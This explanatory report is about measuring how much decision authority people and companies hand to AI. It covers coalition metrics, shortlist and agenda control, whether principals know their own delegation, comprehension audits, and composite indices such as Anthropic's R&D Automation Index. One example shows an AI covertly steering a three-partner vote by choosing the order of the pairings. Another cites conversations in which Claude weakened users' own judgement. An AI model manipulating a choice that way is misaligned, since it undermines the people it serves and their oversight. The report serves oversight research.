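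A sole owner who has never used AI already satisfies this condition, since she is the only member of the only minimal coalition. Reaching the end state therefore shows only that authority is concentrated. Showing a loss of human control also requires the composition metric, which identifies who holds that authority. For Moon and Boudreaux, the danger is that people could not easily restore their own decision-making after reaching the end state.

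One proposal is for policymakers to consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions (groups with enough votes to settle a decision) in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Requiring at least one human in every decisive coalition would allow two AI seats on the five-seat committee, but not three. An organisation that wanted four could still comply by requiring the remaining human's vote for every decision. She would have a formal veto, but if she always signed, the AIs would in practice decide everything.

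Counting coalitions also treats members as separate even when they always vote together. On a five-member, all-human committee, each member's vote is decisive in 37.5% of the possible combinations of other votes. If copies of one AI model hold two of the seats and always vote the same way, together they are decisive in 75% of combinations, while each human is decisive in only 25%. The table shows no all-AI coalition when the model holds two seats. A third copy would give the model a majority, so it would decide every vote.

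These metrics are precise where the voting rule is explicit, but most firms have no written rule that identifies every decisive coalition. Even on the five-seat committee, if all the members are human and always vote as an AI adviser recommends, all ten minimal coalitions still count as human. Besides coalitions, Boudreaux suggests in the interview with RAND tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to make decisions, and whether an AI handles one task or many.

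### Choosing what the human sees

Agenda control is the hardest of the three routes to observe. Boudreaux calls it "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options the AI excluded. When the shop's AI shortlists five of 65 applicants, the owner can appoint whichever of the five she likes. If the AI doesn't recommend a particular one, she has no recommendation to override or move toward.

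Approval data can't show the AI's influence here, because each record begins after the AI has removed the other sixty applicants. Even if the owner turns down half of the shortlists she receives, she may never see the applicant she would have liked best.

Douer and Meyer's general formula can account for the shortlist if the possible outcomes include everyone who applied. Suppose all 65 applicants are equally likely to get the job before the AI draws up its shortlist, and the owner is equally likely to choose any of the five she sees. The shortlist reduces the uncertainty from log₂ 65 = 6.02 bits to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so her responsibility is 2.32 / 6.02 = 0.39. If the calculation counted only the five shortlisted applicants as possible outcomes, her responsibility would be 1. If the AI filled four of the five places with plainly unsuitable people, the shortlist would almost determine her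 choice, and her responsibility would be close to zero.

But this figure doesn't show whether the AI's selection changed who got the job. For that, the employer needs options that somebody drew up without AI. Suppose a company with 20 similar vacancies has an assistant choose five applicants for each from the full pile, without seeing the AI's choices. The manager then picks from the combined list without knowing who proposed whom:

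| The manager's choice appeared on | Vacancies |
|---|---|
| Both lists | 11 |
| The AI's list only | 3 |
| The assistant's list only | 6 |

In six of 20 cases (30%), the AI had left out the person the manager preferred. A company that used only the AI's lists would have recorded all 20 decisions as the manager's free choices, with no sign of these omissions.

The 30% (six of 20 vacancies) needs a benchmark, because two assistants would also produce different shortlists. If the manager's choice is missing from a second assistant's list in five of the 20 cases, any shortlister would have had most of the effect that the AI had. Twenty vacancies are also too few to distinguish six cases from five.

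The comparison takes a lot of time. Twenty vacancies with 65 applicants each mean 1,300 applications, or 65 hours of reading at three minutes each. The comparison also becomes less independent over time if the assistant learns what a good applicant looks like from the AI's earlier shortlists. And it covers only people who applied, so if the AI also wrote the job advertisement, the advertisement may have put off good candidates, who would then appear on neither list.

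For everyday decisions, a person can list her own options before asking the AI for any. Boudreaux says he lays out his own ideas first because he worries he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him. If he kept a record of these ideas, he could later check how often his final choice came from his own list. The record could also supply the first estimate needed to calculate weight on advice.

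An AI can also control an agenda without hiding anything. Three partners are choosing between sites A, B and C for a new shop, and they vote on two sites at a time:

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cal | C | A | B |

Suppose three partners are choosing between sites A, B and C, and an AI sets the order of the votes. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. If the AI puts B against C first, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C against A, B wins overall, and if it starts with A against B, C does. The AI can therefore produce any of the three results if it has the partners' rankings and they vote for the site they prefer each time.

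All three partners see every site, only humans vote, and a majority approves the final choice. The AI still influences the result by choosing the order of the votes. Comparing its list of sites with one drawn up without AI wouldn't reveal this influence, because the AI left nothing out. The partners could discover it by voting on all three pairs of sites, or by having somebody else choose the order at random.

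## Do principals know how much they have delegated?

Asking the principal would be much quicker than collecting logs and running experiments. If somebody asks the shop owner in December how much her AI decides, she might say "about half".

Her answer could be wrong for several reasons. She may have forgotten permissions she granted months ago, or she may not think of overnight price changes as decisions. She may remember choosing the new assistant but not that the AI picked the five candidates. If her bank manager is asking, she may want to sound as if she runs the shop herself.

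The owner underestimates the AI's share more if she counts some of its decisions as her own than if she forgets the same number. Suppose the AI made 100 of the shop's 125 decisions in a week, or 80%. If she forgets ten of the AI's decisions, her estimate falls only to 90 / 115 = 78%, because the forgotten decisions drop out of the total too. If she counts ten of the AI's decisions as her own, it falls to 90 / 125 = 72%.

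### Forgotten permissions

The nearest evidence on forgotten permissions comes from phones. Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, followed 23 Android users, who had an average of 89 apps each, for 22 days. For the first week, the researchers only recorded which data the apps accessed. In the second week, they gave participants a tool for reviewing permissions, and 15 people used it to withdraw 272 of them. For the last eight days, they also sent a daily message saying, for example, how often apps had read the phone's location. Sixteen people then withdrew another 122 permissions, 95 of them in response to a message.

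The participants withdrew 394 permissions, about 17 per person, and restored only seven. One man who learned of 4,182 accesses said he felt as if his own phone were following him.

The participants were surprised, but Almuhimedi and colleagues didn't report asking them to guess the counts beforehand, so nobody can calculate how wrong they were. The messages also encouraged participants to change their settings, and some of the permissions they withdrew were for apps they never used. The study concerns standing permissions, but an app that reads a location isn't making a decision for anyone.

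The shop owner could test herself more directly by listing from memory every permission the AI has, then checking the list against its settings. If 14 permissions are active and she names nine, she has remembered 64% of them. She can then decide which of the other five she would still grant.

### Decisions that nobody notices

People find it particularly hard to report things they do often and out of habit. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies*, combined 106 results from studies comparing people's reports of their digital media use with logs. The two correlated only moderately, and the reports were rarely accurate. Parry and colleagues describe such reports as evidence of what people believe they do, which may differ from what they do.

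These results can't be used to correct the shop owner's estimate, because using a phone isn't the same as delegating to an AI. Even the direction of the error varies. *Cyberoception* (2025) cites research in which people overestimated how often they called and texted, and several studies in which they underestimated their screen time. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites a study of Facebook users who overestimated their time on the site but underestimated their number of visits. The shop owner might likewise overestimate how many hours of work the AI saves her and underestimate how many decisions it makes.

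*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that those who gave their agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. Developers who checked the agent's code carefully didn't necessarily check its actions with the same care. These results are self-reported, and developers who approve an action without reading it probably have little to remember, so they may not recall how often they do it.

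### Stated and logged use of AI

Few studies so far have compared people's reports of their AI use with logs. *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of workers who use Microsoft's Copilot, left the comparison to future research. It can be done, since *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' survey answers to their own conversations, but that paper studied emotional use.

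*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, found that more teachers reported using an AI chatbot than its logs showed. Teachers may have exaggerated, but 40% also said they had shared their phones so that other teachers could use the chatbot, and a log that identifies people by phone would miss the borrowers. The comparison covers only whether teachers used the chatbot, not whether they delegated decisions to it.

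Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of logs from 800 software developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote and deleted substantially more code than before, and they switched between tasks more often. In a separate survey of 62 developers, most noticed little change beyond higher productivity. People may therefore miss large changes in how they work, but the logs and the survey cover different people, so the study can't show how wrong any one developer was about their own habits. It also didn't measure who made the decisions.

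Anthropic (2025) comes closer to measuring delegation. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals about their work with AI. According to The Decoder, 65% described the AI's role as working with them and 35% as handling tasks directly. Anthropic's earlier analysis of Claude conversations found a nearly even split between the two.

The interviews counted people, while the earlier analysis counted conversations, and the samples were different. Both figures can be right if people who let the AI handle tasks directly have about 1.9 times as many conversations as the others. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that people underestimate how much they delegate.

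Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, compared reports and logs for the same people. They recorded the screens and keystrokes of 40 freelance programmers who were building small web applications with AI. For each step that involved AI, they estimated the steps an average person would have needed without it. The *offloading score* is

(*m* − *n*) / *m*,

where *n* is the number of steps the programmer took and *m* is the estimated number without AI. A programmer who takes six steps instead of ten has a score of 0.4.

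Half of the programmers had one hour, and their average score was 0.45. The other half had four hours and averaged 0.31. This fits earlier research showing that people rely more on tools under time pressure. But the two groups reported almost the same mental effort, 3.63 and 3.56, so a principal who judges her delegation by how hard she is working could miss a large increase. Perhaps the deadline made the work harder while the AI made it easier, and the two effects cancelled out. The score measures the work that AI saves, which may include many steps that involve no real decision.

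### Credit for the AI's choices

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports the most direct experiments on whether people know their own share of a decision. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Each student made 100 decisions with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one.

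Douer and Meyer made some students better inspectors than others by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. They used their entropy formula to calculate each student's share of the decision, then compared it with the share a perfectly rational person would have kept. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Best share to keep | Share kept | Own rating |
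|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

(The student accuracies are what the task allowed with the best possible cutoff.)

The largest error was in the second row. Weak inspectors with a strong system kept 46% of the decision when they should have kept 12%, and would have done better by simply obeying the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability compared with the system's. A second experiment with 30 students repeated this condition and found almost the same share, 43%. These students delegated too little, while the usual worry about AI is that people delegate too much.

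Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the students' average ratings of their own contribution closely tracked the shares they had kept, with a correlation of 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately.

However, this shows only that people could tell when they were contributing more or less. Douer and Meyer put the ratings and the measured shares on a common scale before comparing them, which removes any general tendency to claim too much or too little. If every student had claimed twice their real share, the correlation would have been the same. A rating of 4 on the 1-to-7 scale doesn't mean half, because the questions asked how far students agreed with statements such as "I used the indications from the classification system". Treating the ratings as percentages anyway, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, would suggest that students underclaimed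 in all six conditions, by 12 to 32 percentage points.

The students also had an easier job than the shop owner. They repeated one kind of decision, learned at once whether each answer was right, and gave their ratings straight afterwards. Even so, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. An owner who considers her AI mediocre may therefore assume she is making most of the decisions.

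People can also overestimate AI's contribution. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which AI tools made software developers take 19% longer, although the developers believed, on average, that the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR's later results, from early 2026, suggested a real speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable, partly because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The 2025 trial measured speed rather than delegation, but it suggests that people's reports of what AI has changed in their own work may be unreliable, even when they have just finished it.

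### Reasons to give a different answer

Some people know how much they have delegated but prefer not to say. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked paid survey participants whether they had used AI to fill in the survey, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. On the recruitment site MTurk, 38.8% said yes. On Prolific, another recruitment site, nobody did. The Prolific participants may not have used AI, or they may not have believed the promise. Some of the MTurk participants who said yes may have been clicking at random.

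There are good reasons to hide the use of AI. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports an experiment in which people treated others worse the more those others had used a language model. People who said they had used no AI fared somewhat worse than people who had verifiably used none. Under these conditions, a principal gains from understating her reliance on AI, though others may discount what she says. A company trying to impress investors with its use of AI has an incentive to overstate it.

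The wording of a survey can also push people towards one answer. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff about the model Claude Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR pointed out that the lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

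Anthropic told staff in the survey's introduction that it would use the survey to help rule a risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially answered something other than "Unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR found that one of the five never answered the question directly and that Anthropic still counted that person as a no. Given its experience with developer trials, METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affected their own work. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

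The survey was about what a model could do, but a survey about how much staff had delegated to it could easily repeat these mistakes. Following up on only one kind of answer is particularly risky. Suppose six of a company's 16 managers let AI make most of their purchasing decisions. Two of the six wrongly say they don't, and two other managers wrongly say they do, so the survey still counts six. If the company then checks only the managers who said yes, it corrects the two who wrongly said yes but misses the two who wrongly said no, and reports four instead of six.

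### Approval is not a warning sign

We might expect principals to complain once an AI takes over too much of their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could weaken a person's own judgement or control. In some conversations, Claude passed firm moral judgement on people in the user's life, and in others it wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

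Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though they were more common when people discussed topics such as relationships. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

This evidence is closer to delegation than screen time is, because some of these users were letting an AI settle personal questions. But the users rated how much they liked the conversation, not how much they had decided themselves, and they may have liked it because the advice was good. Still, the ratings suggest that asking "Are you happy with how much the AI decides?" is a poor way to find out whether it decides too much.

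### Testing what people understand

An outsider could test how closely people supervise AI instead of asking them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose this for companies that develop advanced AI. They quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

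In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice. The staff have to explain the design, why they chose it, what it does and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to produce answers. Each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it well enough, and the auditors look for evidence that the person understood it when the work was approved.

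The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. A team that fails must pause development of that work, and any release that depends on it, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues also want to protect individuals from punishment, to give them less reason to bluff.

If auditors choose pieces of work at random and a quarter of the company's work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Seventeen audits give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, though. If one fails, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 29%.

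An audit of this kind would be much harder to fool than a questionnaire, but people can understand a decision they didn't make. A researcher could pass by explaining every detail of a design that the AI chose. Padmakumar and colleagues found something similar when they asked programmers ten questions about the code they had just built. Programmers who had offloaded more to the AI tended to understand less, but one group offloaded a lot and still understood their code well because they had used the AI to learn. Failing the audit is therefore good evidence that nobody was really in charge of the work, but someone who delegated a great deal could still pass.

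### Scoring the principal's own estimates

The shop owner can find out how well she knows her own delegation by estimating the AI's share in each area before she looks at the log:

| Area | Her estimate | Logged share | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 95% | 80% | +15 |
| Stock orders | 60% | 85% | −25 |
| Price changes | 50% | 95% | −45 |

She overestimates the AI's share of refunds, perhaps because she forgets the difficult ones it passes to her, and badly underestimates its share of price changes. She should keep the gaps separate, since positive and negative ones would partly cancel out in an average. She also needs to define a decision the same way for her estimate and the log. Otherwise the gap could come from the wording, as it did in the study of food decisions.

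Repeating the exercise every year shows whether her knowledge is improving, but only if she records the estimates and the logged shares as well as the gaps. Suppose she estimates every year that the AI's share of price changes is 50%. If the logged share falls from 95% to 60%, the gap shrinks from 45 points to 10, although she has learned nothing.

For each estimate, she could also give a range that she is 80% sure contains the true share. If she makes ten such estimates, about eight of the ranges should contain the logged figure. If only three do, she is too confident, and others should trust her estimates less for areas that have no log.

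Some decisions will never appear in a log. The owner might ask a chatbot on her own phone whether to renew the lease, think about its answer overnight and then call the landlord, and the shop's software would record none of it. Even a complete log of the conversation wouldn't show whether she had already made up her mind. Somebody has to ask her, preferably within a day or two and about one particular decision. "Who first suggested renewing the lease?" is easier to answer accurately than "How much do you rely on AI?"

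## Can the measures be combined into one total?

A company that has measured its delegation in several ways will probably be asked by its board for a single number. The usual way to produce one is a *composite index*, which puts each measure on the same scale, gives it a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose an auditor scores two companies, A and B, from 0 to 100 on four measures:

| | A | B |
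|---|---|---|
| Count share | 95 | 40 |
| Stakes-weighted share | 20 | 70 |
| Reversibility-weighted share | 5 | 50 |
| Permission scope | 40 | 30 |
| **Index with equal weights** | 40 | 47.5 |
| **Index with half the weight on the count share** | 58.3 | 45 |

A's AI makes nearly all the routine decisions. B's AI makes fewer decisions, but they are larger and harder to undo. With equal weights, B has delegated more. But A has delegated more if the count share gets half the weight and the other three measures get a sixth each, which makes A's score 0.5 × 95 + (20 + 5 + 40) / 6 = 58.3.

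The order changes when the count share has 34% of the weight and the other measures split the rest equally. Equal weights give it 25%, so before publishing the ranking, a board would need a good reason to prefer 25% to 40%.

The auditor could also try every possible set of weights. B comes out ahead in about 65% of them, which shows that the order is open to dispute. The figure doesn't mean there is a 65% chance that B has delegated more, because some of those weights are unreasonable. If A had scored higher on all four measures, no positive weights could have put B ahead, just as with ranking by inclusion.

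Equal weights give three-quarters of the index to who makes the decisions and only one-quarter to what the AI may do, because the first three measures are all shares of the same decisions. If A's AI took over every decision, all three would rise to 100.

The auditor left the override rate out of the total because a low rate can come from either a good AI or an inattentive manager, so nobody would know whether to add or subtract it.

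### Putting the measures on one scale

A share has a natural zero and a natural maximum, but permission scope doesn't. A's score of 40 might mean that its AI is allowed to take 16 of the 40 actions the auditor tracks. An auditor who tracked 80 actions could have given A a very different score.

A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the lowest company gets 0 and the highest gets 100. A and B each come top on two measures and bottom on two, so with equal weights they now tie at 50. Then the auditor adds company C, which scores 60, 40, 20 and 90. C's permissions are so wide that A's rescaled score for permission scope drops from 100 to 17, and B leads A by 50 to 29, even though neither has changed anything. The auditor can avoid this by using fixed reference points for 0 and 100.

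Adding scores also lets a high one offset a low one, and the reverse, which is why a company whose AI makes 95% of its decisions gets a 40. The auditor could instead report each company's highest score, which puts A ahead by 95 to 70. Or she could multiply the four scores and take the fourth root, which puts B ahead by 45 to 25. But multiplying gives a total of zero whenever one score is zero, so a company whose AI made every decision would get a zero if each decision could be undone for free.

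Some measures combine naturally. The auditor can multiply the harm a mistake would cause by how hard it is to undo, because both numbers describe the same decision. No similar formula connects the count share with permission scope, so someone has to judge how much weight to give each.

### Adding grants over time

Cumulative delegation also needs a rule for adding up permissions that the principal grants, renews and withdraws on different dates. Suppose the shop owner gives the AI's permission to set prices a weight of 30. Permission to run clearance sales has a weight of 10, but 8 of those points cover price cuts that the AI could already make. She might keep a running total, adding whatever is new and subtracting whatever she takes back:

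| Event | Running total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| July: grants pricing | 30 | 30 |
| September: grants clearance sales | 32 | 32 |
| November: withdraws pricing | 2 | 10 |
| January: renews clearance sales | 12 | 10 |

The running total becomes wrong in November, when she subtracts all the points she had counted under pricing. Those include the 8 overlapping points, which cover price cuts the AI can still make in a clearance sale. In January she adds 10 points for a renewal that gives the AI no new authority.

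The correct total is the sum of the weights of all decisions that the principal's active permissions allow, individually or in combination, with each decision counted once. The principal should recalculate it from the list of active permissions each time.

The total can also rise when she grants no new authority. Suppose the shop starts selling online and stock orders become much more important, so she raises their weight from 20 to 35. The index rises by 15 points, but at last year's weights it doesn't change. Both results are useful, because she has granted no new permission but more of her business now depends on one she granted earlier. She can report the change at the old weights as newly granted authority and the rest as a change in importance.

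A total for today doesn't include how long the AI has held its authority. To include time, the principal could multiply points by years, so that 30 points held for two years make 60 point-years. Point-years never fall, even if she withdraws every permission, so they don't measure how much authority the AI has now. They are useful for judging how long her staff have gone without practice.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

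In September 2026, Anthropic published figures from a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index measures work in one field rather than everything a principal has delegated, but most of the same problems apply to it.

Its scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its model from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks and skills. O\*NET's descriptions are too broad to show which parts of AI research have been automated, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks, such as monitoring a training run and catching problems as they arise. It then rated how far current AI automates each task. Anthropic calls the levels AL0 to AL5:

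| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Looks things up, suggests ideas or polishes text | Work much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
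| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. That share includes the 26% that Claude led, so work at AL3 alone made up at least 64%.

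The step from AL3 to AL4 is the most relevant to decision authority. At AL3, people still make the decisions within a task. At AL4, they choose the task and approve the result, but Claude decides much of what happens in between. The index is therefore closer to a measure of authority than the share of code Claude writes is, but it doesn't measure how carefully anyone checks the result before approving it.

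A single figure is easy to misreport. For example, the Argentine news report *Anthropic midió cuánto trabajo hace Claude y ya llega al 26%* (iProfesional) describes the 90% as work with any AI involvement, but work at AL1 and AL2 also involves AI.

Another news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude analyzed how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

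A share of "work" also depends on how much each kind of task counts. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the results but no weights, as do most press accounts, and the choice could matter a great deal. Imagine a laboratory with three kinds of task, where AI leads only the first:

| Weight | Writing code for experiments (AL4) | Monitoring runs (AL3) | Choosing experiments (AL2) | Share at AL4 |
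|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per kind of task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Number of tasks in the records | 100 | 40 | 10 | 67% |
| Hours staff spend on it now | 100 | 200 | 200 | 20% |
| Hours staff spent on it before AI | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 71% |

Weighting by current staff hours is the most misleading, because the hours disappear as the AI takes over. In this example, coding took 1,000 hours before AI and now takes 100, so the task that AI has changed most gets the least weight. Weighting by the number of tasks in the records has the opposite problem, because it includes work that people only started doing once AI made it easy. It also gives the choice of experiments only about 7% of the total weight, although that choice probably affects the laboratory's future more than the code does.

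The cutoff at AL4 may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If a large amount of work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved all of it to AL4. The share at AL3 or above already exceeds 90%, so it can hardly rise however much more Claude takes over. Publishing the share at every level each month would show changes that these two measures miss.

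The judge's ratings may also be wrong. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". If Claude wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, then with 90% of the work at AL3 or above, the true share at AL4 would be about 19% instead of the reported 26%.

But an error that large should have been visible in February. If half of the work was at AL3 then, the same error would have put about 5% at AL4, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. So if Anthropic used the same judge and instructions for both months, a constant error can't explain most of the rise. The trend is probably more reliable than the percentages themselves. Having people rate a few hundred of the tasks independently would be a better test than this arithmetic.

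The one related check by outsiders is a METR investigation, published in November 2026, for which Anthropic provided internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That fits a large rise in AI-led work, but a company could also double its pace without delegating more, for example by buying more computers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

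METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

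### Use and loss of control

Even an accurate index of AI-led work would not measure whether people had lost anything. A programmer who has AI write all of her code may have more control over her software than before, because she can finally build what she wants. An index based only on AI use would group her with a programmer who no longer understands his own product and ships whatever the AI produces.

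The same is true of companies. Two laboratories could both have an index of 26% even if staff at one could take the work back within a week and staff at the other no longer know how to do it.

This objection is right about the level of the index, but a rise in the index is still useful. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a sign to outsiders that a laboratory's supervision arrangements may already be out of date. If the laboratory reviews them once a year, a quarter of its work could pass from people to AI between two reviews. The trend can help investigators decide where to look and how often, though it doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. An investigator could interview staff in the areas where the index rose fastest, or give them a comprehension audit.

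A flat trend can also mislead, for instance if the staff who understood the work leave one by one while AI's share of it stays the same. Readers therefore need both the index and a measure of what people can still do.

### When the number becomes a target

Once an index affects a company's reputation or legal duties, the company has a reason to change the number without changing who decides. One of the easiest ways is to split decisions. Suppose a regulator limits AI to half of a company's purchasing decisions. The company's AI makes 900 a year and its managers make 300, so the AI's count share is 75%. The managers then start recording the supplier, price and delivery date of each purchase as separate decisions. On paper they now make 900 decisions, and the AI's share falls to 50%.

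An index of tasks has the same weakness. If Anthropic's 378 detailed categories all counted equally (a made-up assumption), Claude would lead about 98 of them. Splitting 50 of the other categories into three would bring the total to 478 and cut Claude's share from 26% to 21%. Epoch AI's sensible rule is to split a task if its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. But people disagree about which tasks meet that test, so someone who wanted a lower figure could usually find a reason to split. Epoch AI also deliberately described tasks that require research "taste" in more detail. If AI is slow to take over those tasks, the extra detail lowers the automated share whenever each task counts equally.

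A laboratory could also require a researcher to click "continue" halfway through each task. The work may then look more like AL3 than AL4, even if she never clicks anything else.

A composite index also lets a company improve its score by changing whichever component is easiest to change. Company B could withdraw permissions that its AI never uses and lower its scope from 30 to 10. Its equally weighted index would fall from 47.5 to 42.5, while its AI went on making the same large, irreversible decisions. Withdrawing the permissions does reduce the AI's authority and is worth doing, but B most needs to reduce the AI's authority over those decisions.

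A company may have reasons to push the number up or down. A high share of AI-led research could impress investors or support a call for the whole industry to slow down, while a low share could reassure a regulator. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development, and such an agreement would give every company a stronger reason to care how its tasks were classified.

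Companies can make the total harder to manipulate by fixing the units, categories and weights before anyone sets a target. If they have to change a definition, they can publish the old and new figures side by side for a year, so that a drop caused by relabelling is easy to spot. An outside auditor could also regroup a random sample of decisions without knowing which grouping would favour the company. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like these. That should help if the evaluators can examine how the company defines a task as well as the final percentage.

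### Reporting a profile instead

The alternative to an index is a *profile*, which reports each measure separately. Company A's profile of 95, 20, 5 and 40 shows that its AI makes many small decisions that are easy to undo, and neither index (40 or 58.3) shows this. With a profile, a reader who cares only about irreversible decisions can also use that figure alone instead of accepting the auditor's weights.

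Anthropic's publication already provides a small profile, with the automation index listed beside figures on agent oversight and computing power but not added to them. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. For AI-driven R&D, the share was about 12%. Raj reports the company's warning that computing power is an imperfect measure of a laboratory's focus on safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. Combining computing power and Claude's share of the work into a weighted total would hide this problem.

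Chan and colleagues want to track both the extent of AI research automation and its consequences, since people might lose oversight of the research process. Measures of extent and oversight are most useful together, because each can rule out explanations that the other leaves open.

If a distributor's AI decides 20% of its spending in the first year and staff override 6% of that amount, the share of all spending that the AI decides and nobody overrides is 19% (0.2 × 0.94). If the AI decides 50% in the second year and staff override 2% of that, the share rises to 49% (0.5 × 0.98). The figures can be multiplied because the override rate is a share of the spending the AI decides.

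Rising stakes and falling overrides are a reason to worry, but the AI may have improved. The distributor can check by planting known errors among its large orders. If staff catch 90% of them in both years, the AI's error rate has fallen from about 6.7% (6% / 0.9) to 2.2% (2% / 0.9), and the larger orders may well be justified. If staff catch 90% in the first year and only 30% in the second, the AI's error rate is still about 6.7%, but it now controls far more money and staff miss most of its errors.

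Other pairs work in a similar way:

| Change | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission scope widens but the count share stays flat | The owner is preparing for a busy season | Nobody is withdrawing unused permissions | Ask who requested each permission and why |
| AI-led work grows but review hours stay flat | The new work is simple and safe | Staff approve work they haven't read | Compare review times for easy and difficult work |
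| The count share stays flat but staff do worse when the AI is off | New staff are still learning | Experienced staff have lost their skills | Test the same people again after some practice |

A profile can become too long to be useful. Ten measures form 45 pairs, and some of those pairs will look alarming by chance. A company could also draw attention to the three measures that make it look best. Choosing a few measures in advance and publishing all of them every time limits both problems. But this choice is a crude form of weighting, since every measure left out gets a weight of zero.

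A profile also can't supply a single threshold. If a board wants to stop delegating when the total gets too high, it can set a limit of 50 on an index, and everyone will know whether the company has reached it. With a profile, it needs a limit for each measure, say 90 for the count share, 60 for stakes, 40 for irreversibility and 50 for permission scope. Company A is over one limit and company B is over two, so both have to stop if breaking any limit is enough, but only B does if it takes two. The board still has to decide how much each measure matters, though it can argue about a limit on irreversible decisions instead of a decimal weight.
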